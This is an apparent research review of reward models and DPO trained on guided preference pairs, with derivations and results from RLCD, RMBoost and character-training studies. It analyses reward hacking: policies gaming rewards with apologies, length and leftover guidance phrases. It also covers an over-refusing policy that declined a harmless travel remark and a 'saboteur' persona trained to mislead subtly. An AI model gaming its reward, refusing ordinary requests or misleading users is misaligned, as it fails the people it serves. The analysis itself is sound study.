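The Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when the reward model's predicted probability equals this share. The predicted log odds are simply the difference between the two scores, so the best scores satisfy

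$$r(x,a) - r(x,b) = \log\frac{p_+(a)\,p_-(b)}{p_+(b)\,p_-(a)} = \log\frac{p_+(a)}{p_-(a)} - \log\frac{p_+(b)}{p_-(b)}$$

One formula meets this requirement for every pair of responses at once:

$$r^*(x,y) = \log\frac{p_+(y \mid x)}{p_-(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

The constant *c(x)* can differ between prompts, because the loss never compares responses to different prompts.

The first term is a log-likelihood ratio, the score one would use to guess whether a response came from the guided or the unguided model. A response scores high if guidance makes it more likely, whether or not anyone prefers it.

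With human labels, if people prefer *a* to *b* 80% of the time, *a* will be the chosen response in 80% of the pairs that contain both, however rarely the model writes either one. A new generator or a reworded principle changes the reward learned from labels assigned by construction, even when nobody's preferences have changed.

The result assumes unlimited pairs and a reward model flexible enough to give any response any score. It also assumes that every response is possible under both distributions, since a response that occurs only with guidance would have an infinite ideal score. Real training sets rarely contain the same response twice, so the reward model has to rely on features such as length, tone and correctness. It learns roughly how much more common each feature is among guided responses. Revision also violates the independence assumption, because the chosen response depends on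 the draft, so there may be no set of scores that fits all the pairs exactly.

This reward ranks responses by quality only if guidance multiplies the probability of better responses by a larger factor than the probability of worse ones. Guidance can raise average quality without meeting this condition.

### An example with three kinds of response

Suppose users ask how long to boil an egg, and the guidance is to be careful about accuracy. Some responses are clear and correct, some are correct but bury the answer in qualifications about altitude and egg size, and some are wrong.

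| Response | Unguided | Guided | Ideal reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and correct | 50% | 50% | log(0.5/0.5) = 0 |
| Correct but over-qualified | 20% | 40% | log(0.4/0.2) = +0.69 |
| Wrong | 30% | 10% | log(0.1/0.3) = −1.10 |

The guidance helps by cutting wrong answers from 30% to 10%, and the reward model correctly learns to mark down wrong answers. But it also learns to prefer over-qualified answers to clear ones, giving the over-qualified answer a two-thirds probability of winning.

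More data would not correct this, because the chosen response is over-qualified and the rejected one is clear in 20% of the pairs, while the reverse is true in only 10%. Clear answers are just as common without the guidance, so they gain nothing from it. Someone who ranks clear answers first and wrong ones last would agree with the label in 37% of pairs, disagree in 27% and have no preference in the rest.

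The reward model can also exaggerate a side effect of the guidance. If a developer generates nine unguided responses and keeps the highest-scoring one, that response is almost never wrong, but it is over-qualified whenever at least one of the nine is. This happens 87% of the time (1 − 0.8⁹), more than twice the rate among the guided responses.

Opposite guidance can remove the problem if both prompts have the same side effect. Suppose the rejected responses come from a negative prompt that produces 20% clear answers, 40% over-qualified ones and 40% wrong ones. Their rewards become +0.92, 0 and −1.39 respectively, which is the right order. Over-qualified answers no longer earn a positive reward because they are equally common among the chosen and rejected responses. This supports the advice of Yang and colleagues to word the two prompts as similarly as possible.

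### Random and systematic errors

Even good guidance produces some wrong labels. If these errors are random, they weaken the reward model's preferences without reversing them. Suppose people prefer one response to another 90% of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of 2.20. If 20% of labels are flipped at random, the better response is chosen in 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of pairs. The gap shrinks to 1.05, but the better response still scores higher.

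A developer can make up for random errors with more data. If a share *e* of the labels is wrong at random, it takes roughly 1/(1 − 2*e*)² times as many pairs to learn a preference as well as with error-free labels. That is about 3 times as many when 20% of the labels are wrong and 25 times as many when 40% are.

Systematic label errors are worse than errors spread evenly across prompts. Suppose labels are right 80% of the time on 90% of prompts, but only 20% of the time on the rest, which are simple questions that the guidance makes the model overcomplicate. Average label accuracy is 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20%, or 74%. With enough data, a reward model that can recognize simple questions will score the better response 1.39 higher than the worse one on most prompts, but 1.39 lower on simple questions. If the labels were instead right 74% of the time on every prompt, the reward model would score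 the better response 1.05 higher on all of them.

Two datasets with the same label accuracy can therefore produce reward models of very different quality. A larger or better-trained reward model may make more mistakes on the first dataset. A reward model that could recognize a better response, but could not tell simple questions from the others, would learn the average gap of 1.05 everywhere and rank all the responses correctly.

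Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, write the training loss in a way that separates these cases. If ρ(*x*) is the probability that the label on example *x* is wrong, the expected loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(1-\rho(x))\,L_{\text{clean}}(x) + \rho(x)\,L_{\text{noise}}(x)\big]$$

where $L_{\text{clean}}$ is the loss against the correct label and $L_{\text{noise}}$ the loss against a wrong one. The wrong label dominates wherever ρ(*x*) is above one half, even if the average over the whole dataset is low. Pan and colleagues also argue that ordinary training inevitably overfits wrong labels. That seems too strong when the errors are random and the dataset is large, although a big network trained repeatedly on a small dataset can certainly memorize individual mistakes.

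### What happens when researchers add errors

In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) replaced between a quarter and all of the labels in HelpSteer2, a human preference dataset, with random grades. The labels range from −3 (the first response is much worse) to +3 (the first response is much better). They then trained reward models based on Llama 3.1 8B on the corrupted data and tested them on the benchmarks RewardBench and RM-Bench.

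A random grade reverses the original preference three times in seven and turns it into a tie one time in seven, so on average it is no more informative than a coin flip. Replacing half of the labels with random grades is therefore roughly like having labels that are 75% accurate. The second column of the table gives this equivalent accuracy, assuming the original labels were all correct.

| Labels replaced | Equivalent label accuracy | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
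|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 84.3% | 65.4% |
| 25% | 87.5% | 80.4% | 65.5% |
| 50% | 75% | 75.7% | 62.9% |
| 75% | 62.5% | 72.2% | 59.7% |
| 100% | 50% | 53.2% | 45.2% |

Afsharrad and colleagues write that performance with 25% random labels matches the clean result. It does on RM-Bench, but on RewardBench it falls by almost 4 points. Some of that drop may be chance, since the scores do not always fall as more labels are randomized. For example, accuracy on RewardBench's reasoning questions was 61.9% with half of the labels replaced and 72.4% with three quarters replaced.

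Reward models evidently tolerate a lot of random error, since they kept most of their ability to rank responses even with 75% of the labels replaced. RLCD's labels agreed with an outside reward model on 54% to 74% of pairs, below the third row of the table. If the errors in these labels were random, a reward model trained on them would probably be weaker but still useful.

The researchers also tested "systematic shift noise", which moved each affected grade up or down by one. This barely changed the results, even when it affected every label. But a one-grade shift can never reverse a preference. At most it turns a slight preference into a tie or a tie into a slight preference. The experiment therefore shows that reward models tolerate errors in the strength of a preference, but it did not test guidance that makes responses worse on a particular kind of prompt. All these results also come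 from a loss designed for graded labels, and Bradley-Terry training on chosen-and-rejected labels might be more sensitive to noise.

Labels by construction don't grade how much better the chosen response is, so the guided response is chosen whether it is far better or almost identical. This may make the reward model somewhat less accurate. When Afsharrad and colleagues ignored the grades and used the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, the reward model made 433 errors on RewardBench, compared with 282 when they used the grades. Its errors were also larger. In those cases it scored the worse response higher by 3.8 on average, compared with 0.5. The two models may score on different scales, so the sizes of their errors are harder to compare than the numbers of errors.

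Pan and colleagues flipped 20% of the labels in three datasets that rate responses individually. On HelpSteer, a reward model with ordinary training then explained only 9% of the variation in clean test labels. A model trained with their method, which ignores examples whose labels conflict with those of similar examples, explained 31%. The gains were smaller on UltraFeedback (40% to 46%) and PKU-SafeRLHF (64% to 77%).

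The method works because a randomly flipped label stands out among its neighbours. If guidance worsens the responses to most simple questions, however, the wrong labels are consistent with each other and the few correct ones stand out. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their approach may fail when errors look like a consistent pattern.

### Length, style and leftover guidance

Any feature that guidance makes more common raises a response's reward, and some of these features are much easier to detect than quality. In early experiments, Yang and colleagues included politeness in many of RLCD's positive prompts, and the policy quickly learned to raise its reward by starting most responses with "Thank you" or "Sorry". The researchers then removed many of the mentions of politeness.

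The ratio shows why such an opening is so attractive to a policy. If 30% of positive-prompt responses start with an apology and 3% of negative-prompt responses do, an apology adds log(0.30/0.03), or 2.3, to the log ratio, and its absence adds log(0.70/0.97), or −0.3. A policy can therefore gain 2.6 with a single word. That is more than twice the gap between a clear answer and a wrong one in the boiled egg example.

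When the prompts asked only for harmlessness, the policy often gave replies that had nothing to do with the conversation. An irrelevant reply is a safe response to an offensive message. GPT-4 still preferred this policy to untrained LLaMA-7B in 81% of comparisons, because it was also judging only harmlessness, not helpfulness.

Length can produce a reward with no upper limit. Suppose guided responses average 200 words and unguided ones 150, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 50. The log-likelihood ratio is then a straight line:

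$$\frac{200-150}{50^2}\,(L - 175) = 0.02\,(L - 175)$$

Here *L* is the number of words, and each extra word adds 0.02 to the score. A 400-word response scores 4 points more than a 200-word one, which gives it a 98% chance of being preferred, but hardly any guided responses are that long. Long responses score highly because they are even rarer without guidance than with it, so the reward keeps rising at lengths well beyond any the guidance produced.

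An example from Yang and colleagues is consistent with a preference for length, though it cannot prove one. Asked what Thomas Edison invented, untrained LLaMA-7B answered "An alkaline battery." The policy trained with RLCD wrote a long paragraph that credits him with over a thousand inventions and mentions the light bulb several times. This answer is clearly more comprehensive, as the researchers say, but it also wrongly says Edison invented the video camera.

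Traces of the guidance itself may be the strongest shortcut. If 5% of guided responses contain a phrase such as "as you asked" and only 0.05% of unguided ones do, the phrase adds log 100, or about 4.6, to a response's score. It will add the same amount when the reward model later scores responses to ordinary prompts without guidance. A rare trace has little effect on average label accuracy, so a developer who checks only that figure could easily miss it.

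### How well RLCD's reward models matched people

Yang and colleagues tested their reward models on 2,000 human-labelled pairs from the same Anthropic collection as their prompts. Each figure is the share of pairs in which the reward model gave the higher score to the response people preferred.

| Source of training labels | Harmlessness, 7B generator | Harmlessness, 30B generator | Helpfulness, 7B generator | Helpfulness, 30B generator |
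|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCD | 52.4% | 55.9% | 64.4% | 66.7% |
| Judge | 35.6% | 45.7% | 60.6% | 66.2% |

On harmlessness, the reward model trained on LLaMA-7B's pairs was barely better than chance, given a margin of error of about 2 points with 2,000 pairs. The helpfulness results were much better, though RLCD's advantage over a judge almost disappeared with the larger generator. The four RLCD figures rank in the same order as the label agreement rates the researchers measured separately (54%, 60%, 68% and 74%).

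RLCD's reward models were also more confident than those trained on the judge's labels. With the 30B generator, they gave the response people preferred on helpfulness an average probability of 0.63, compared with 0.55 for the judge's models, though accuracy was nearly equal. Yang and colleagues think this is because RLCD's labels are binary, while the judge's were probabilities, often close to one half.

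The policies did better than one might expect from these accuracies. People compared 200 pairs of responses for each row and task below. The two policies' scores add up to 9, so a score above 4.5 favours RLCD. GPT-4 compared 1,000 pairs, and its column gives the share in which it preferred RLCD.

| RLCD's opponent | Generator | Harmlessness, people | Harmlessness, GPT-4 | Helpfulness, people | Helpfulness, GPT-4 |
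|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained LLaMA-7B | 7B | 5.44 | 83% | 6.52 | 91% |
| Untrained LLaMA-7B | 30B | 5.59 | 79% | 6.42 | 81% |
| Policy trained on a judge's labels | 7B | 5.62 | 85% | 5.88 | 85% |
| Policy trained on a judge's labels | 30B | 4.71 | 60% | 4.51 | 48% |
| Policy imitating positive-prompt responses | 7B | 4.51 | 70% | 5.73 | 90% |
| Policy imitating positive-prompt responses | 30B | 4.80 | 65% | 5.72 | 75% |

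Both tasks show a clear improvement over untrained LLaMA-7B, but the more accurate reward models from the larger generator did not make it noticeably larger. A third task, writing story outlines, gave similar results with the small generator. With the large generator, people still slightly favoured RLCD over the judge's labels (4.76), but GPT-4 preferred RLCD in only 36% of comparisons.

### Why near-chance reward models still helped

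It is surprising that a reward model that agrees with people 52% of the time could make a policy noticeably less harmful. Yang and colleagues suggest that the human labels may contain errors or biases. This would make a reward model look less accurate than it is, but probably not by enough to explain the result. If a fifth of the test labels were wrong at random, the true accuracies would be about 54% and 60% instead of 52.4% and 55.9%.

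Pan and colleagues estimate much more noise than that in the same Anthropic collection, HH-RLHF. They used Cleanlab, a program that flags labels that look wrong given a model's predictions. It flagged 39.0% of examples in HH-RLHF and 47.8% in SHP, which is based on votes for comments on Reddit. It flagged far fewer in PKU-SafeRLHF (1.4%), HelpSteer (3.6%) and UltraFeedback (6.1%).

The two high figures are probably not real error rates. HH-RLHF and SHP record only which of two responses people preferred, while Pan and colleagues' method treats each response separately, so a good response that lost to a slightly better one looks mislabelled. If 39% of the labels were wrong at random, even a perfect reward model could match only 61% of them, yet RLCD's helpfulness models matched up to 66.7%. The harmlessness labels could be noisier than the helpfulness ones, but the estimate cannot show that.

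More likely, the test pairs were harder than the distinctions the policy needed to learn. Anthropic's pairs mostly compare two attempts by an assistant that was already fairly well behaved. When asked for help with slander, untrained LLaMA-7B might encourage it or refuse. A reward model trained on RLCD's pairs can learn to tell those responses apart and still be unable to choose between two polite refusals.

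Reinforcement learning also averages over many scores. Each training step used 512 responses, and the researchers chose among 20, 40, 60 and 80 steps. If the reward model has a weak but consistent tendency to score harmful responses lower, the effect can add up over 10,000 or more responses, even if the model often ranks individual pairs wrongly. The researchers noticed that performance declined with too many steps, as one would expect if the reward model judged broad differences correctly but not finer ones.

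The comparison with imitation supports the idea that the policy mainly learned to resemble positive-prompt responses. With the 7B generator, people rated RLCD's policy no more harmless than one trained to imitate those responses (4.51 to 4.49), although GPT-4's ratings favored RLCD's. For helpfulness, RLCD was clearly better than imitation, and the reward model was also well above chance.

Random errors could also explain the weak harmlessness score. If 54% of labels are right and the errors are random, 40,000 pairs contain about as much information as 250 clean ones. At 74%, they contain about as much as 9,200 clean pairs. A reward model trained on the equivalent of 250 clean pairs would be poor but could still learn an obvious difference.

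High agreement with people doesn't guarantee a good policy either. In another experiment, Yang and colleagues gave the judge a few worked examples before it labelled LLaMA-30B's responses. The resulting reward model agreed with people on 57.0% of the harmlessness pairs, more than any of RLCD's reward models did. But the policy trained with it gave almost the same reply to every prompt. When told "I just flew from LA to Atlanta on Delta flight 349", it apologized and said it wasn't sure how to help. GPT-4 rated it more harmless than RLCD's policy in 58% of comparisons and less helpful in 57%.

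More recent results also suggest that a reward model's accuracy in predicting labels is only loosely connected to the safety of the model trained with it. Pan and colleagues' method had a large advantage in predicting labels, but only a modest advantage in safety when they used their reward models to train Qwen2.5-7B. The share of safe responses rose from 72.7% to 74.5% on HarmBench and from 65.8% to 68.4% on DAN, two collections of prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. Training lasted only 20 steps, so a longer run might have widened the difference.

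### RMBoost and the value of mixing

RMBoost creates pairs by having a model deliberately improve or damage a draft. Shen and colleagues trained reward models on these pairs, on existing preference data, and on a mixture of the two. People had labelled the existing pairs for question answering and summarization. The general prompts came from UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 had scored the responses. The table shows the accuracy of three of the reward models on held-out pairs from the existing datasets. The model in the last column was trained on a mixture that used pairs labelled by a judge instead of RMBoost's pairs.

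| Reward model and task | Existing pairs | RMBoost pairs | Existing and RMBoost | Existing and judge-labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Nano-1, questions | 63.7% | 61.3% | 68.0% | 61.3% |
| Gemini-Nano-1, general | 79.7% | 74.6% | 90.2% | 76.2% |
| Gemini-Nano-1, summaries | 74.6% | 71.5% | 77.3% | 73.8% |
| Gemini-Nano-2, questions | 67.6% | 60.6% | 68.4% | 65.2% |
| Gemini-Nano-2, general | 93.0% | 79.3% | 94.1% | 89.1% |
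| Gemini-Nano-2, summaries | 80.5% | 73.4% | 82.8% | 79.7% |
| PaLM 2-XXS, questions | 70.3% | 64.1% | 75.0% | 64.1% |
| PaLM 2-XXS, general | 90.6% | 78.1% | 93.8% | 89.6% |
| PaLM 2-XXS, summaries | 71.5% | 66.8% | 72.7% | 70.3% |

Reward models trained on RMBoost's pairs alone were 2 to 14 points less accurate than those trained on the existing pairs. Adding RMBoost's pairs to the existing ones raised accuracy in all nine cases. Adding judge-labelled pairs instead lowered it in all nine, so the gain did not come simply from having more data.

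Enough human labels can correct the mistakes a reward model learns from guided pairs. In the boiled-egg example, two thirds of the generated pairs that compare a clear answer with an over-qualified one favour the over-qualified answer. Suppose people prefer the clear answer 80% of the time. Then there must be about 56 human-labelled pairs for every 100 generated ones before most of these comparisons favour the clear answer. The existing datasets contained about 15,000 pairs for question answering, 34,000 for general prompts and 93,000 for summarization, so the reward models were trained on plenty of other data that could offset RMBoost's errors.

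Shen and colleagues also made pairs with RLCD. Without the existing data, RMBoost won four of the nine cases, RLCD won four, and they tied in one. With the existing data mixed in, RMBoost won eight and tied in the other. RMBoost's pairs may add more variety because its instructions cover several qualities at once.

These differences are less certain than they look. Almost every accuracy in the study is a multiple of 1/256, which suggests that the researchers tested on 256 pairs each time, though they list much larger test sets. If so, the margin of error on a result of 65% is nearly 6 points. The largest gain in the table, from 79.7% to 90.2%, also starts from an unusually low figure, since the other two reward models scored above 90% on the same existing pairs. The consistent direction of the results is better evidence than the size of any one gain.

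Response length may explain part of RMBoost's success. For the question-answering pairs, Shen and colleagues divided the length of each chosen response by that of the rejected one. The most common ratio was above 1 with both RMBoost and RLCD, so a reward model could learn from either that longer is better. RMBoost's ratios were closer to those in the human-labelled pairs, and the researchers think this partly explains why its reward models did better. A reward model that overvalues length will make fewer mistakes on a test where people also tended to prefer the longer response. RMBoost's advantage could shrink on tests without that tendency, such as pairs of nearly equal length.

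The researchers then used the reward models to choose the best of nine responses. Gemini-Pro, a larger model that had learned from the existing preference pairs, compared the choices and generally favoured those of the RMBoost reward model. This is a more practical test than accuracy on fixed pairs, because the reward model has to find the best response among several from the same model. The result still depends on Gemini-Pro's judgments, and Gemini-Pro may itself have learned from those pairs to favour longer responses.

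When Shen and colleagues generated pairs with GPT-4 instead of the weaker GPT-3.5, accuracy rose in all eight comparisons, by 0.8 to 3.1 points. LLaMA, PaLM 2 and GPT-4 are now several generations old, and a stronger generator may not help designs that pair guided responses with unguided ones. As models make fewer mistakes without guidance, $p_+$ and $p_-$ differ less in correctness, and the reward may depend more on length and style.

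## What does a policy learn when trained on guided pairs directly?

Like a reward model, a policy trained with DPO learns from how much more common a response is among the chosen responses than among the rejected ones. The constant β controls how strongly this ratio affects the policy.

### The ideal policy

For a prompt *x* with chosen response $y_c$ and rejected response $y_r$, the DPO loss is

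$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

This is the reward model's loss with $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ as the score, so the same ideal scores minimize it:

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \log \frac{p_+(y \mid x)}{p_-(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

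Dividing by β and removing the logarithms gives the ideal policy:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{p_+(y \mid x)}{p_-(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Here *Z(x)* makes the probabilities add up to one. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) derives the same formula and shows that it holds even if the Bradley-Terry model describes people's preferences poorly. Reinforcement learning would also produce this policy if the reward were log(*p₊*/*p₋*) and β set the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

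In the simplest design, the starting model writes the rejected responses without guidance, so $p_-$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ are the same distribution. When β = 1, they cancel, and the ideal policy is exactly $p_+$. It responds to the plain prompt as the starting model would if it were given the guidance.

A smaller β exaggerates whatever the guidance changed. According to Pan, Cai and colleagues, developers often set β between 0.03 and 0.1, which raises the ratio to a power between 10 and 33. The table applies the formula to the boiled-egg example.

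| Policy | Clear and correct | Correct but over-qualified | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided model | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| Ideal policy, β = 1 (the guided model) | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| Ideal policy, β = 0.5 | 37.5% | 60% | 2.5% |
| Ideal policy, β = 0.1 | 0.2% | 99.8% | under 0.1% |

A developer who cares mainly about accuracy might be happy with β = 0.5, since it gives fewer wrong answers than the guided model does. At β = 0.1, the policy gives almost no wrong answers, but also almost no clear ones. Guidance doubled the share of over-qualified answers and left the share of clear ones unchanged.

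Exaggeration is useful when the ratio is higher for the right responses. Suppose the rejected responses come instead from the earlier example's negative prompt, which produces as many over-qualified answers as the guidance does. The ideal policy then gives 82% clear answers at β = 1 and over 99.9% at β = 0.1.

### Why real training stops short

Suppose the policy already matches the guided model, with 50% clear answers and 40% over-qualified ones. At β = 0.1, the score difference between the two kinds is 0.1 × log 2, or 0.07, which implies a 52% chance that the over-qualified answer wins. It wins in 67% of the pairs that compare them, so the loss keeps pushing the policy toward over-qualified answers. The predicted chance reaches 67% only when the policy writes about 410 over-qualified answers for every clear one. Developers usually stop long before that, after one or a few passes through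 the data with small updates.

The earliest updates are close to plain imitation of the guided responses. At the start, the policy and the reference are identical, so every pair has a predicted probability of 50% and gets equal weight. Training raises the probability of the chosen responses and lowers that of the rejected ones. But the rejected responses are typical of what the policy writes, and probabilities must add up to one, so lowering them has no effect on average and only the push towards the chosen responses remains.

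Pan, Cai and colleagues prove a version of this for training in which the current policy keeps generating new rejected responses. With a small β, DPO is then almost the same as imitating the chosen responses. In their test on UltraFeedback prompts, the model scored 12.7% on AlpacaEval 2 before training, 35.8% after imitation and 37.6% after this kind of DPO. With guided pairs collected in advance, the cancellation is exact only at the first update. As the policy moves away from the old rejected responses, lowering their probability starts to matter, and the exaggeration can begin.

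Stopping training early also helps keep the policy from overshooting even the formula's ideal. Overshooting can happen because real responses rarely appear in more than one pair, and the loss on a single pair keeps falling however far apart the two probabilities move.

### Which side of the pair matters more

If training begins as imitation, the quality of the chosen responses should matter a great deal. Pan, Cai and colleagues tested this with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They collected five responses to each prompt, ranked them with a reward model, and trained the policy on different pairs of them. When the rejected response was always the worst, replacing a low-ranked chosen response with the best one raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 25.8% to 36.5%. When the chosen response was always the best, replacing a high-ranked rejected response with the worst one raised the score only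 from 33.6% to 36.5%.

Widening the quality gap while keeping the chosen responses identical added 1.4 points in one comparison and 0.8 in another. On this evidence, a developer would gain more by improving the guided response than by making the rejected response worse. Low-quality chosen responses can even make the model worse. On prompts from Open Assistant 2, another dataset, training on low-ranked chosen responses and the worst rejected ones lowered the score on IFEval, a test of instruction-following, from 74.3% to 66.5%.

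These experiments don't measure the effect of wrong labels, because the reward model ranked every pair. The accompanying theoretical argument for caring less about rejected responses is limited to cases where those responses differ only in ways that are rare among the chosen ones. In the egg example, over-qualified answers are common among the chosen responses, so changing the rejected responses alone reduces the ideal share of such answers at β = 0.1 from 99.8% to under 0.01%.

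Kim, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Examination of Preference Learning through the Lens of Instruction-Following*, found that the gap between the chosen and rejected responses mattered more than the quality of the chosen response. They wrote prompts with four to six constraints that a program can check, such as ending with a one-sentence summary or using exactly seven parentheses. Llama 3.1 8B wrote 64 responses to each prompt, and they paired the responses according to how many constraints each one met. They trained the same model on these pairs with DPO. These are the IFEval scores after training on prompts with four constraints.

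| Constraints met by the chosen response | Rejected response meets 3 fewer | 2 fewer | 1 fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 79.0% | 78.7% | 74.6% |
| 4 | 79.2% | 77.4% | 74.1% |

Chosen responses that met every constraint were no better for training than ones that missed one, provided the gap between the chosen and rejected responses was the same. But reducing that gap from three constraints to one lowered performance by about five points.

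The two studies probably disagree because different models wrote their chosen responses. In the study by Pan, Cai and colleagues, many of the responses came from models other than the policy, so the policy could learn from a good chosen response something it rarely did itself. In the study by Kim, Goyal and colleagues, the policy wrote both responses, and the quality of the chosen ones varied little. Guided pairs from a single model are more like the pairs in the second study, and pairs from a stronger teacher are more like those in the first.

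Kim, Goyal and colleagues also found that pairs whose responses begin with the same text usually worked slightly better than pairs whose responses were written separately. The gain was largest when the chosen response met only one more constraint than the rejected one (79.6% compared with 76.7% on IFEval). Shared text leaves fewer accidental differences for the policy to learn, so pairs made by revision may have a similar advantage.

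### Character training with a separate teacher

In the character training by Maiya and colleagues, the chosen responses came from a guided teacher, GLM 4.5 Air, and the rejected ones from a smaller, unguided student. The ratio that the student learns from therefore has two parts:

$$\log \frac{p_+}{p_-} = \log \frac{\text{guided teacher}}{\text{unguided teacher}} + \log \frac{\text{unguided teacher}}{\text{unguided student}}$$

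The first part is the effect of the constitution, and the second would remain even if the constitution were blank. A small β exaggerates both. For example, if GLM uses bulleted lists twice as often as the student, DPO treats lists exactly as it treated over-qualified answers about eggs.

Maiya and colleagues set β to 0.1 but added two terms to the loss. One penalizes differences from the starting model, and the other rewards the student for giving the chosen responses a high probability. Both should limit the exaggeration. After DPO, each student generated 10,000 reflections on its own character and 2,000 conversations with itself, then trained on them.

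Most of the results come from students that had completed both training stages, but one test separates the stages. The original model answered a question in its usual style, and the trained student then had to continue the conversation after the user wrote "Tell me more". A classifier guessed which of the eleven personas had written the continuation, and its F1 score (where 1 is perfect) measures how recognizable the persona was.

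| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on guided pairs | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| DPO and the second stage | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

DPO on guided pairs taught the students most of the character, even though the constitution was no longer in their prompts. The trained students also stayed in character more reliably than models prompted with the constitution when users told them to stop role-playing.

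A judge model rated the fully trained students more coherent than the same models prompted with the constitution in 89% of comparisons for Llama, 93% for Qwen and 57% for Gemma. If DPO had only reproduced the student's own guided behaviour, there should have been little difference. The stronger teacher and the second stage may both have helped. But GLM 4.5 Air was both judge and teacher, so it may have favoured responses that resembled its own. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that using models as judges could make the evaluation circular.

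The three students also became more alike. The average correlation between their rankings of about 150 character traits rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after training with the "loving" constitution. The researchers attribute this to character training, but the students shared a teacher as well as a constitution. Having GLM write both responses in each pair, the chosen one with the constitution and the rejected one without it, would separate the two influences.

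Side effects on ability were mostly small. The saboteur persona reduced Llama's score on the ARC Challenge science questions from 59.2% to 41.9%, which makes sense because its constitution calls for subtly misleading answers. Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, also fell from 54.7% to 47.9% with a persona devoted to humanity's flourishing and to 47.4% with the loving one, though neither constitution was meant to make the model less truthful. Those drops are about four times their standard errors, so they are unlikely to be due to chance, but Maiya and colleagues describe the saboteur's losses as the only notable ones.

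### When teacher and student are the same model

In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, the teacher is a frozen copy of the student with a constitution in its prompt. The constitution describes an agent that is cautious with its own resources, but not excessively. The agent should prefer a guaranteed $40 to a coin flip for $100, but a 75% chance of $600 to a guaranteed $5. Training moves the student's probability for each word towards the teacher's.

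The researchers wrote twelve versions of the constitution and tried them on two sizes each of Qwen and Gemma. With the constitution in the prompt, all four models made the intended choice about equally often, but their students differed. Both Gemma students roughly matched their teachers, while the Qwen students improved early and then levelled off well below theirs. The Gemma students had hardly changed after the first two million tokens of training, so a short run would have suggested that the Qwen students learned more.

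Testing the guided model therefore can't predict how much of its behaviour the student will learn. How much the student appears to have learned also depends on the test. On differently worded questions, such as ones with the decision embedded in a longer task, the best Qwen students made the intended choice 90% and 95% of the time, more often than their prompted teachers. The researchers picked these students as the best of twelve, so the figures are somewhat inflated.

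For comparison, the researchers trained models with DPO on 600 pairs labelled by a mathematical formula for the intended degree of caution. Even correct labels did not guarantee good behaviour on new kinds of question. When the researchers removed the list of options, these models often answered in the format of their training examples and put the whole budget on the gamble.

Distillation also had a side effect in all four models: it increased the students' preference for immediate rewards, although the constitution contained no such instruction. Guidance can therefore change more than its author intended even when one model fills both roles.

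### Learning from rubrics and complaints without pairs

This kind of training is called self-distillation. A student that matched its frozen teacher perfectly would become the guided model, which is also the ideal DPO policy at β = 1. In the egg example, 40% of its answers would be over-qualified, rather than 99.8%.

In *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation*, Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026) gave the teacher a separate rubric for each medical or scientific question. They first tested whether the rubric improved the responses of four Qwen models. The average share of the rubric that responses satisfied rose by 43 to 46 percentage points for medicine and 31 to 35 for science. But the judge scored the responses on the same rubric the model had just read, so the test measures how closely the model followed the rubric.

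The researchers estimate that the students recovered about 20% of this gain in medicine and 11% in science. These fractions are rough, since the untrained models scored 5 to 9 points lower in the second set of measurements than in the first. On two other benchmarks with their own rubrics, the students improved by 0 to 6.6 points in medicine and 2.6 to 10.6 in science. They evidently learned something that applies beyond the training rubrics, although a judge assigned every score.

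An audit of medical claims found, however, that one student's responses became less accurate after training. A language model extracted and checked the factual claims in the student's responses to 300 prompts. Before training, the average response contained 15.8 claims, of which 30.5% were false. After training, it contained 25.8 claims, of which 35.1% were false, so the number of false claims per response rose from about five to about nine. Reinforcement learning with a judge that scored responses on the rubric produced about seventeen. The audit relied on a model's judgement and covered only one student, but a response can clearly satisfy more of a rubric while becoming less accurate.

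Users' messages can serve as guidance in the same way. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, show the model what the user wrote after a response and ask it to use this "future" message to guide its answer. They then compare the probability of each token in the original response with and without the message:

$$A_i = \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

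Here *o* is the user's next message and $y_{<i}$ is the response up to that token. In their example, a user asks for a yes-or-no answer on whether water is wet and receives "YES, water is wet." The user replies "I said YES or NO only." Conditioning on this reply makes the extra words less probable, so training discourages them. The sum of these scores over the whole response is the log ratio between the guided and unguided model, which is the same reward that an ideal reward model learns from guided pairs.

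The method relies on the claim that a model which has seen the next message is "often better aligned". To support this, Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four models on about 50,000 exchanges from WildFeedback. AlpacaEval 2 scores rose from 37.9% to 46.1% for Qwen3-4B, from 49.3% to 51.9% for Qwen3-8B, and by about a point for two versions of Olmo 3. Qwen3-4B's score on difficult mathematics and coding prompts fell slightly, from 9.0% to 7.8%. The messages therefore probably helped overall, but the results don't show how often the guided model was right about a particular response.

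Self-distillation avoids one likely weakness of the guided responses that Liu and colleagues tested, because the model never has to write a reply to the complaint. But the model can still learn to treat one user's demand as if every user had made it.

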